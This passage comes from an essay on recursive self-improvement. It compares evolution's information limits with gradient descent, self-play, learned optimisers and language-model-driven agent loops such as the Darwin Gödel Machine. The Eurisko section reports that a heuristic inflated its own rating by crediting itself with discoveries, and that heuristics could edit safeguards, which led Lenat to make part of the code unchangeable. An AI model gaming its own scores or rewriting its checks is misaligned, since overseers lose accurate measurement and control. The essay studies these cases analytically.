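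d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/λ

where λ is the curvature in the directions that still need improvement. Suppose that 20 directions have a curvature of 1, and a billion others have a curvature of one billionth each. The curvatures add up to 21, so random steps make progress in the 20 steep directions about as fast as on a round bowl with 21 dimensions. Halving the distance in those directions takes about 70 trials, not 3.4 billion. The flat directions hardly improve, but they have little effect on the score. If they did need improvement, λ would be tiny and the search would be very slow.

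Evidence that fine-tuning has this property existed before anyone tried evolution strategies on large models. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed that adjusting a small set of numbers that each shift many parameters together can work as well as adjusting every parameter separately. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested the idea on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each model and task, they made 240 randomly altered copies and measured how the best score in a group of copies depended on the group's size. The gains flattened beyond about 30 to 40 copies. Some flattening is normal for the best of many random draws, but if the effective dimension grew with model size, larger models should have needed larger groups, and they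 did not. Liang and colleagues did not measure the curvatures, so the evidence for the explanation is indirect.

They also found that scores often rose and then fell during training. Their explanation is that the steep directions improve quickly, and then random drift in the many flat directions slowly lowers the score. One remedy they suggest is to reduce the noise over time, which the one-fifth rule also does near the bottom of the bowl.

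### Where the easy search comes from

Random search works on these models only because gradient descent has already done most of the training. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola used an even cruder method than an evolution strategy. They generated up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a trained model, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. For the same training computation, this roughly matched PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on a range of tasks, but part of its success came from voting, which also helped the other methods. One such search took 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors.

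When Gan and Isola applied the method to untrained networks, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. The method also failed on GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, a very small trained model. In larger trained models, a higher proportion of random changes helped. Gan and Isola conclude that large-scale training leaves a model in a region with many useful variants nearby, and that finding such a region may still need a structured method such as gradient descent.

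Those variants are also not all better at reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of one model's score came from questions it had already solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had previously got wrong. Gradient-based reinforcement learning showed a similar mixture.

Even for fine-tuning, random search is not always a good choice. Wang, Chen and Tang write in *CurvZO* that methods using only scores are typically slow or unstable, and that their main attraction is low memory use.

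### What a gradient needs and what it leaves out

Gradient descent needs an objective that changes smoothly with the parameters, and many objectives people care about do not. A tiny change to a model's parameters usually leaves all its answers the same, so the number of correct answers has a slope of zero almost everywhere and jumps elsewhere. Developers often use a smooth substitute, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. For a program's source code, there may be no good substitute. Nesterov also describes old software that returns only a score and is too expensive to modify. In such cases the search has to rely on scores, or on a proposer that can make good guesses.

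A gradient also gives no help with choosing the objective. If the smooth substitute differs from what the developers want, gradient descent will improve the substitute just as efficiently. And it does not improve the optimiser. On the stretched bowl, the tenth halving of the distance takes up to 35 steps, just like the first, because the update rule never changes. The object level improves quickly while the meta level stays the same. (Researchers can use gradient descent to train an update rule, but that is a second optimisation problem, with an objective of its own.)

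Neither gradient descent nor random trial and error plans ahead, but in a million dimensions gradient descent is at least 20,000 times as fast. It is faster because it gets more information from each trial, and a controller can get much more information without becoming any better at planning. Yudkowsky's example of the genetic code shows how badly blind mutation can do, but we can infer little from it about the speed of other methods that don't plan.

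## What does biological evolution show about speed without foresight?

Evolution shows that a process with no plan can produce intelligence. It is also the main evidence that such a process is slow, because life began nearly four billion years ago and animals that do science appeared only very recently. Biologists have tried to calculate how much information selection can add to a species' genes in one generation, to find out how much of this slowness is unavoidable.

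### One bit per generation

Suppose every pair of parents has four offspring and only two survive to breed. Selection has removed half the candidates, which provides one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the parents have sixteen offspring and two survive, selection keeps one in eight and provides three bits. With n offspring per pair, the limit is

log₂(n/2) bits per generation

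This limit is for the whole species, however many members it has, and every trait under selection has to share it.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early estimate of how fast natural selection accumulates genetic information in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He related the information gained to the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. His standard rate works out at about 0.29 bits per generation. He put the total since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, at around 10⁸ bits, or 12 megabytes.

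Robert Worden derived the formula above in 1995. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends it and explains why real rates should usually be lower. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at once is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten of four bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. About one individual in sixteen has the right four bits by luck, and their descendants need about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

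About 300,000 generations separate living people from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 300,000 bits, or about 37 kilobytes. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, estimate that 49 megabytes would hold about 80 English books, so 37 kilobytes would hold about a sixteenth of one book. That information would have had to cover the human immune system, skin, gut and skeleton as well as the brain.

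### How recombination raises the limit

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay described a model in which selection works much faster. Each genome is a row of positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. With 10,000 positions set at random, the average genome has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50. If the less fit half of the population dies, the survivors average about 40 more good positions than the whole population did. MacKay counts that as 40 bits gained from a single halving. The gain is possible because each death removes many bad positions at once.

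A population without sex can't sustain these gains. If the fitter half of a million different clones survives and reproduces each generation, only copies of the best clone remain after twenty generations. Further progress then depends on new mutations, at about one bit per generation. Recombination mixes the survivors' genomes, so their children vary nearly as much as the previous generation did, and the next round of selection gains nearly as much again. The spread in fitness, and therefore the gain per generation, grows with the square root of the genome size G. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, this allows gains of roughly 10,000 bits per generation. Selection could then set every position in about 10,000 generations, and the human line has had thirty times that many.

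Yudkowsky came across the same problem by accident. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), he accepted the limit of one bit and calculated that the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information. He then wrote a simulation to check the calculation, and it gave a different result. In a later summary, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he attributed the error to assuming that each death removes only one harmful mutation. He still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the history of life, since nobody observes species gaining thousands of bits per generation.

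Worden calls MacKay's model absurd because it treats fitness as a sum. Cells depend on chains of chemical reactions, and a chain stops if one enzyme fails, so fitness is more like a product. But treating fitness as a product is not enough to restore the old limit. Ranking genomes by the product of many small advantages gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the advantages' logarithms, so killing the lower half would still remove many bad positions at once.

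Selection makes much less progress when the effect of one change depends on what is at other sites in the genome. Peck and Waxman compare two extremes for a genome of five million sites. If the sites have independent effects, selection changes about three-quarters of them and reaches the best possible genome. If every site affects every other, progress stops after about 17 changes, at a genome that any further single change would make worse. Real genomes are somewhere between these extremes, so no single figure applies to all of them.

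Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the size of the population, and C measures, in bits, how unequal its members' chances of reproducing are. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. Kimura's and Worden's limits correspond to C alone. N appears because each generation requires N separate draws of a parent, and selection can bias each draw slightly. A population gets close to the limit only when selection on each gene is weak. If only the carriers of one new variant can breed, for example, every draw provides the same information.

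With a population of 10,000 and C = 0.03, the limit for a sexual species is 600 bits per generation. Over the human lineage's 300,000 generations, that is about 22 megabytes, 600 times the earlier figure. Hledík and colleagues doubt that a rate close to this was sustained, because some selection was probably strong and some probably changed direction. Their result shows that one bit per generation is not a universal limit, but it doesn't show that real species have exceeded it by much.

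### How long one improvement takes

The spread of a single mutation is easier to calculate, and Yudkowsky uses two standard formulas for it. If a mutation raises fitness by a fraction s, its probability of spreading through a population of size N is about 2s, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent therefore disappears by chance about 94 times in 100. When it does spread, spreading takes about 875 generations in a population of half a million.

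The human line has had time for about 340 such steps in a row. Unrelated improvements can spread at the same time, but a mutation that helps only when another is present cannot spread until the other is common. Yudkowsky thinks this is why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains with small adjustments, even though selection for intelligence was probably intense.

Much of evolution's slowness comes from the length of a generation. A software loop that ran one round a minute would complete 300,000 rounds in seven months. But evolution also tested each generation very thoroughly, through the whole lives of thousands of individuals. A software loop gets the full benefit of its speed only if a quick test provides as much information as those lifetimes did.

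### Sex and mutation rates

Sex changed the meta level, but it is hard to tell how much it sped up evolution. In MacKay's model, the speedup is up to ten thousandfold for a genome of 10⁸ bits. In the formula of Hledík and colleagues, sex only doubles the limit, so any larger benefit has to come from bringing populations closer to it. Their simulations show that, for the same amount of selection, populations with recombination maintain more information. Very strong selection removes this benefit because it leaves too little variety to mix. Sex can also be a handicap when adaptation depends on particular combinations of genes, because it breaks up those combinations.

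Mutation rates can evolve too. *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* describes a simulation in which every genome has 50 working bits and 50 switches. The working bits have to match a target, and each can mutate only if its own switch is on. The switches have no direct effect on fitness, and they mutate a hundred times less often. Every 8,000 births, a tenth of the target changes at random. Genomes with more switches turned on adapt sooner after each change, so their descendants, which inherit the switch settings, take over. As a result, the population adapts faster over time.

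This is recursive self-improvement by random mutation and selection, though on a very small scale. It can't go on for long because a genome has only 50 switches to turn on. It also depends on the target changing. Once a genome matched a fixed target, every further mutation would do harm, and selection would favour turning the switches off.

Larger changes to the meta level have been rare. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry list eight major transitions in how living things store and pass on information, from the first replicating molecules to language. According to *Disentangling the schema turn* (2025), each transformed how life evolves as well as life itself. Having eight such transitions in nearly four billion years fits Yudkowsky's picture of a protected meta level.

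### The hominid argument

Yudkowsky's main evidence against steeply diminishing returns to intelligence comes from human evolution. If each advance took exponentially more selection than the last, the advances should have come further and further apart. On his rough dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. If the second step had been ten times as hard as the first, it would have taken 32 million years.

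Three named fossils are a poor measure of progress because the two steps between them may not have been equally large. Yudkowsky therefore also points to brain size, which grew at a steady or slightly rising rate. He adds that if returns had fallen steeply, other species should have nearly caught up while the leading species struggled with the harder steps. Millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest, whereas only one species has a complex language.

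The argument holds only if selection on intelligence was roughly constant, and it probably wasn't. As hominids did more with their brains, more of their competition would have depended on brains. If selection on intelligence rose a thousandfold, each step may have taken much more optimisation effort, though no more time. *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007) reports that a constant rate of selection could not explain the number of recently selected variants in humans, and links the speed-up to population growth, since larger populations produce more new mutations. Yudkowsky notes that much of this change may have concerned diet and skin colour. The human line also did not necessarily change more than its relatives did. A 2007 study by Bakewell, Shi and Zhang, covered in National Geographic's *Chimps have more adaptive genetic changes than humans*, found that selection had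 favoured changes in more genes on the chimpanzee line than on the human line.

Yudkowsky replies that stronger selection leaves little room for diminishing returns. A mutation that brings only a tiny advantage will probably disappear, so evolution would have nearly stopped if the advantages had become very small. This argument sets a minimum for each mutation's reproductive benefit, which may differ from how much the mutation improves intelligence. If people preferred the cleverest mate available, being very slightly cleverer could have brought many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would get no such bonus when working on a scientific problem.

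Even with these doubts, human evolution does not look like a search that was running out of improvements. Worden calculates that new design makes up at most a few per cent of the human brain, and that the rest of the change was mainly growth. His calculation relies on the disputed speed limit, but the anatomy also suggests that a fairly small set of changes to an existing brain was enough for a very large gain in ability.

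### Lucky planets

Intelligent observers can exist only where intelligence evolved, so they will find that it evolved in their own past however unlikely that was. Yudkowsky illustrates this selection effect with people who have five hours to pick five locks, each of which takes ten or a hundred hours on average. Almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, a hundred-hour lock takes about as long on average as a ten-hour one. A very hard lock is about equally likely to open in any minute of the five hours, so its difficulty affects how many people succeed but hardly affects when they open it.

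The same reasoning about selection effects makes the history of life a poor guide to how often blind search gets from chemistry to intelligence. The origin of life or of complex cells may have needed extraordinary luck. But the reasoning also implies that very hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over a planet's history, hundreds of millions of years apart. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans are probably too short to contain one, so selection effects leave the hominid argument mostly intact.

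### Culture as a second loop

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that humanity's rapid rise came mainly from cultural transmission, a large resource that evolution had hardly used before. Most of what other animals learn is lost when they die. Once people could pass on enough of what they learned, each generation started with more knowledge, and progress no longer depended on genetic change. Pope doubts that AI will make a similar leap, because developers already carry a great deal over from one model to the next.

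This would explain why human abilities kept growing after brains had almost stopped changing, and it means that anyone making the hominid argument should not credit selection on brains with science and industry. But language and the capacity to learn from others still had to evolve. AI may also have untapped resources. For example, what a language model works out in one session is usually lost at the end, unless someone stores it or uses it for training.

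Culture is also weak evidence about simple controllers, because the people who propose new tools and methods can plan, even if nobody plans the whole process. Culture does show that a loop can speed up greatly by keeping more of what it finds, without the proposer improving.

### Does AI development resemble evolution?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks people will not create artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way evolution created brains. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he distinguishes an outer algorithm, which searches, from the inner algorithm it produces. Evolution was the outer algorithm and did all the design work. The brain was the inner algorithm, and it can learn new things without waiting for evolution to change it. Byrnes expects engineers to write the learning algorithm themselves. In his preferred analogy, the genome corresponds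 to the program code, a lifetime of learning to training, and evolution to the engineers.

One of his reasons is that engineers built aircraft by studying flight, not by breeding generations of flying machines. Another is that automated search suits things that are quick to test and too complicated to design by hand, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs, whereas learning algorithms follow fairly simple principles and can take weeks to run. Evolution had to test each change to the brain's learning algorithm over whole lifetimes.

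Language models fit Byrnes's picture only partly. Engineers wrote the training algorithm, as he expected, but gradient descent largely shaped the trained model, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Byrnes accepted that GPT-3, an early large language model, learned in a limited sense, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. His argument is strongest as a warning about which speeds to compare, because a generation of evolution is much more like a researcher's change to the training code than like one step of gradient descent.

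Evolution also has abilities that gradient descent lacks. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* points out that one mutation can add a physical structure that operates again and again throughout an animal's life, such as a circuit that adjusts the connections in its brain. In a standard language model, each weight acts only once while the model produces a word or part of one. Gradient descent would have to build every repetition of a loop separately, with each small adjustment helping on its own. (A model that writes out its reasoning partly gets round this, because it goes through the same weights again for every word.)

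Some people object to calling evolution slow and stupid. Natural selection acts wherever things copy themselves with variations, so it can't be replaced with a better program the way a genetic algorithm can. The variations need not be random, either. Some bacteria have genes for taking up DNA that has already worked in other bacteria. Software can copy itself across the world in seconds, and machine learning can supply the variations, so selection among AI systems could be far faster than among animals. This is a good reason not to forecast AI progress from the pace of genetic evolution. But this kind of selection favours whatever gets copied most, which may not be the most capable system, and if machine learning supplies the variations, some of the speed comes from a better way of proposing changes.

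## Can a loop with a simple fixed rule improve the way it learns?

The mutation switches in the last section let a population adapt faster, but each genome had only 50 of them. A loop could in principle change much more about how it learns, including the rules it uses to propose changes and the procedure that turns experience into skill. Researchers have been building such loops since the 1970s. In the most successful ones, people chose the outermost rule and the score, and the loop could not alter either.

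### Heuristics that edit heuristics

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on a program called Eurisko in 1976. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, and stopped producing good ideas when it reached fields that those heuristics did not fit. *EURISKO* (1983) describes his remedy, which was to store heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so that one heuristic could edit another, or itself. For example, one heuristic was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded, and Eurisko applied it to other heuristics.

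Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet at random, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided later changes. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament, where most rivals brought about twenty large ships. The organisers then changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won in 1982. One general rule from the first year, to prefer solutions that are nearly extreme, helped to design the second fleet quickly, so the loop had kept something about how to search as well as a design.

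Lenat saw a similar effect in a simulation of animal evolution. Random mutation produced almost no progress. Eurisko then recorded which changes tended to occur together in improved animals and made those combinations more likely. After that, a single generation could produce an animal with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. The loop found some coordinated changes from simple statistics, although Yudkowsky has argued that such changes need a planner.

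However, Lenat guided Eurisko during the 1,300 hours of computing that produced the fleet designs. About every twelve hours, he removed heuristics that he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40, and thought that neither could have won without the other. The controller therefore included a skilled researcher, and we cannot tell from the tournaments how far the heuristics would have got without him. Outsiders could not examine the program for decades because its source code was missing until November 2023, when it turned up in a public archive of Stanford files, as White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*.

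The heuristics could also corrupt their own scores. One of the first that Eurisko created soon had almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could edit ordinary safeguards too, so Lenat finally made a small part of the code impossible for them to change. Eurisko needed this protected meta level to keep its scores meaningful, although Yudkowsky later treated such a level as something that holds a process back.

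Producing good new heuristics was also much harder than Lenat had expected. AM had edited short pieces of code, and a small edit to a short mathematical definition often gives another sensible one. A heuristic could run to more than a page, and edits to it were nearly always useless or harmful. Lenat got better results by splitting heuristics into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Even then, 500 hours of work on mathematics produced only eleven valuable new heuristics, and no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on Eurisko, Lenat started his next project, Cyc, to supply the program with general knowledge.

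Later researchers mostly avoided the problem of fragile code by building the learner as a neural network, in which a small change usually has a small effect.

### Self-play

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without using any human games. Its neural network, which started with random weights, took a board position and produced a probability for each move and a prediction of who would win. Before each move, the program simulated 1,600 continuations of the game. It concentrated on moves that the network rated highly or that had turned out well in earlier simulations, and then usually played the move it had explored most.

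Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B only 10. The search looks further along A, finds that it usually leads to losing positions, and spends 80 per cent of its simulations on B. Training then adjusts the network so that it gives B about 80 per cent straight away. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training lowers this error for each position:

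(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …)

Here v is the predicted result and z is the actual one (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Each p is the network's probability for a move, and each π is the share of the search's simulations that went to that move. The result of a game provides at most one bit of information, but the search also grades the moves in every position, so a game of 200 moves provides 200 detailed corrections.

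The next search starts from the improved network, so it spends less effort on bad moves and produces better corrections. That makes self-play a case of recursive self-improvement. DeepMind's results show how much the network could learn from search. DeepMind's strongest version had an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that program by 100 games to none. AlphaZero, announced later in 2017, applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI processors to generate the games.

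This speed depended on the nature of the games. The program could simulate Go perfectly and with little computation because the rules are short and exact. If the simulated rules had been wrong, the network would have learned from the search moves that win only in the simulation. The program could also identify the winner of every finished game without human judgement, and self-play supplied an opponent of suitable strength at every stage. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of the rules to search with, but it still needed to learn from real games and their results.

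AlphaGo Zero planned each move, often many turns ahead, but it did not plan its own training. It did not choose what to practise or redesign its network, and its update rule stayed the same throughout.

### Optimisers that train one another

The update rule can be trainable too. A learned optimiser is a neural network that trains another network by deciding how to adjust its parameters. Developers train the optimiser by trying it on many problems and adjusting it so that the networks it trains make smaller errors. They usually make these adjustments with a hand-designed optimiser such as Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes a learned optimiser that, once trained, could train new learned optimisers from scratch, although it had itself been trained by a hand-designed one.

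Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed the hand-designed optimiser. They started with ten randomly initialised learned optimisers and used them to train one another. About every three hours, a fixed procedure compared two of them on 100 tasks, such as classifying images and modelling language. It kept the better one and the optimiser that had been training it, but half the time it then assigned a different trainer at random. An optimiser that trained others well therefore tended to remain in use as a trainer.

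The run lasted ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, or up to 120 million core-hours. At first, the optimisers learned slowly or became unstable, because the optimisers training them were also random. After several days, some were as good as Adam with one fixed step size for all tasks. By then they also trained one another better, so progress sped up. By the end, they outperformed Adam even when Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's step size separately for each task.

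For part of the run, improvement got faster as the system got better, while the computing power stayed the same. This is an example of acceleration without a planner, at least on the score that Metz and colleagues used. But some of the acceleration was recovery from a very bad start. A loop that used Adam as its trainer would have had a competent trainer from the first hour, and Metz and colleagues do not report whether their method produced a better optimiser than such a loop would. Their comparison of the final optimisers with Adam also covered only the kinds of task used in training.

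### A machine-discovered learning rule

Reinforcement learning needs an optimiser and a rule that turns actions and rewards into targets for the network to learn from. People have usually designed such rules by hand. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes a method for discovering one automatically.

Their rule is a neural network, the meta-network, which started with random weights. It reads a short stretch of an agent's experience, including its rewards and its own predictions, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards. The researchers left the meaning of some predictions open, so training could determine how they were used. Many agents, each playing its own game, learned from the same meta-network. The system worked backwards through their recent updates to calculate how a small change in the meta-network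 would have affected their scores, and gradient descent then adjusted the meta-network to raise those scores.

The first version, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari video games. Its average score on those games, taken over the middle half of the scores, was 13.86 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1, according to notes on the paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). This beat all the earlier hand-designed rules in the comparison. On games that weren't used in its discovery, the rule beat published methods on the ProcGen games and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in the difficult dungeon game NetHack.

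Discovery took 64 hours on 1,024 specialised processor cores. A second version, Disco103, used 103 environments and 2,048 cores for 60 hours. It did about as well as the first on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison, so a wider range of experience seems to produce a more general rule. People still designed the agents, the form of the updates and the procedure for improving the meta-network. That procedure never changed, so a better rule helped the agents learn better but did not improve the method of discovering rules.

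Independent tests of Disco103 in small, simple games gave more mixed results (Luo, 2026, *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*). The rule's weights are fixed once discovery ends, but it carries a memory from one update to the next. In a game of catching a falling object, Disco103 still learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. With the memory reset after every update, it failed when the rewards were much smaller than normal. The memory therefore lets the rule adapt to the agent it is training. Luo also reversed the game's controls partway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover better than DQN, a well-known hand-designed method, but the advantage disappeared when both could store the same amount of past experience.

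In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) asked whether discovering a learning rule requires games designed by people. He replaced them with sixteen games whose rules came from random neural networks, and trained a new meta-network from scratch on eight graphics processors. The run used 225 million steps of experience, about 1/150 of what Disco57 used. The resulting rule beat its random starting point on all 26 test games, including six designed by people, but DQN did better on 25 of them. So the loop can start to improve a learning rule with very modest resources. Whether it could produce a competitive rule from random games is still unknown, because Gaspard had the resources for only one small run.

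### Rewriting the optimiser's code

Some newer loops edit an optimiser's source code instead of its numbers. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) started with a simple optimiser that uses a small trained network to adjust its settings as it searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. A language-model agent rewrites the optimiser, and a second agent rewrites the first agent's instructions and its own. The loop also keeps an archive.

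After 100 rounds, the best optimiser scored 0.967 on sixteen test functions, where 1 means finding the lowest point every time. The starting optimiser scored 0.883 and the best rival 0.894. Yu and colleagues describe this as a 121.7 per cent improvement, but they measure it from the worst rival's score. The second agent often made blunt edits, such as banning small adjustments to settings and telling the first agent to try entirely different search methods.

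The optimiser started out simple, as the paper's subtitle ("from zero") suggests, but the controller did not. The second agent's original instructions were long and named many existing algorithms to try, and the language model already knew a great deal about optimisation. The agents could not edit the evaluation or the main loop. Yu and colleagues did not test a version in which the second agent could not rewrite itself, so their results show that the loop found a better optimiser, but not that it became better at finding optimisers.

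### How fast could a search for improvers be?

In theory, a loop can find the best of a million programs very quickly without any planning, provided it scores them the right way. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) models a finite set of programs that write other programs. Each has a fixed probability of writing each of the others. In every round, the current program writes a candidate, which replaces it if the candidate has a lower score. A program's score is the average number of rounds the loop needs to reach the best program from there.

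One of Wang's examples has four programs, which we can call A, B, C and D. A is the best, so its score is 0. B writes A three-quarters of the time, so its score is 4/3. C writes each of the four equally often. Half the time it writes C or D, which are no improvement, and the loop has to try again:

S(C) = 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4/3 + ½ × S(C), so S(C) = 8/3

D never writes A, but it writes B 58 per cent of the time. Its score is about 3.1, only slightly worse than C's. A test of whether a program could write the best program directly would have rated D worthless.

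Wang then simulated sets of up to about a million programs. The first program chose candidates uniformly at random, and each of the others could write 10 to 100 programs, with random probabilities. The average number of rounds grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of rounds. Blind guessing in a set of a million would take about a million tries.

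A rough calculation shows why this is possible. If each program can write about 50 others, then about 50 programs can write the best one, 2,500 can write one of those 50, and 125,000 can write one of those 2,500. Nearly every program is therefore within four or five steps of the best, where each step is one program writing another. At about 50 tries per step, reaching the best program takes a few hundred tries, as long as the score shows which programs are closer to it.

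That score is the main obstacle, because to calculate it Wang had to know which program was the best and how likely every program was to write every other. He points out that this took longer than checking all the programs. The model also assumes that the set of programs never changes, that programs learn nothing from earlier rounds, and that the score contains no errors. All of its programs write working programs, whereas most random edits to real software break it. The result shows that a simple loop can be fast if it can recognise a good improver, but it doesn't show how a loop could do that.

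Wang suggests testing improvers on design tasks with measurable results. Metz and colleagues had an unusually convenient test, because training an ordinary network is very similar to training an optimiser. An optimiser that did well on their 100 tasks was therefore likely to be good at training optimisers too. Most skills do not transfer so directly. Getting better at Go does not help a program design a better learning rule, so a loop meant to improve the rule would need a separate test, and each trial might take a whole training run.

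## What happens when a language model proposes the changes?

Random edits to a program nearly always break it. A language model trained on a lot of code can read a program and write a plausible change, and the result often still runs. Since 2025, many researchers have replaced random mutation with such a model and kept the rest of the evolutionary loop mostly the same.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

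*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one coding agent, which was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold with two tools. One tool ran commands, and the other could only show or overwrite a whole file at a time. Every later agent used a rewritten version of this scaffold.

A cycle begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The choice is random, but some agents have better odds than others. Each agent's weight in the draw is

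w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of test tasks it solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solved half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. One that solved a fifth of them has a weight of only 0.047. But once the better agent has nine children, its own weight is down to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to become the next parent. Weak agents therefore get a turn eventually.

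Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It picks one improvement that should help with any software project and describes it as a request to a programmer. The parent makes the requested change to its own code, and the modified copy is the child.

The loop then tests the child on a benchmark. The main experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. The agent has to change the project's code so that a set of hidden tests passes. Every child attempts ten tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt fifty more. The few that score best attempt another 140. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. About half the children qualified, and the loop discarded the others.

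After 80 cycles, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. That roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent, though some companies' private agents did better. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

The weights of the language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed, so all the improvement was in the scaffold. Some edits let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. Others had it attempt a task several times and ask a model to choose the best attempt. Part of the gain therefore came from using more computation on each task, and Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents cost more to run than the original.

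Scores on the tasks that guided the search overstate the progress, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores selects partly for luck. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used during the run, but only 30.7 per cent of the full set.

The SWE-bench run seems to have found more general improvements than the Polyglot run. Its best scaffold scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the scaffold that had evolved on that benchmark. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original scaffold. The Polyglot scaffold raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. The Polyglot run had tested its scaffolds with OpenAI's o3-mini, so the search may mostly have fixed weaknesses that Claude didn't share.

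### Did the agents get better at rewriting agents?

To find out which parts of the loop mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions with one part changed. Every version started at 20.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 14.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks.

| Version of the loop | Best SWE-bench score | Best Polyglot score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
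| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made every edit, the loop still gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench. Most of the progress therefore did not require the improver to improve. Without that improvement, the score rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The full system differed only in letting each agent rewrite itself, so the other 11 points are evidence of recursive self-improvement in the sense used here. The full system also produced working child agents more often, 51 per cent of the time against 32.5 per cent.

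That evidence is suggestive but not strong. The full version cost more than twice as much to run as the version with a fixed rewriter. On Polyglot, the ten-point gap between them is five tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full version on Polyglot and got similar results, averaging 40.7 per cent over three runs, but they report no repeats for the other versions.

The archive made a larger difference than self-modification. Without the archive, one bad edit handicapped every later agent, and the Polyglot score did not rise. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from cycles 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A loop that always built on the top scorer would probably have skipped them.

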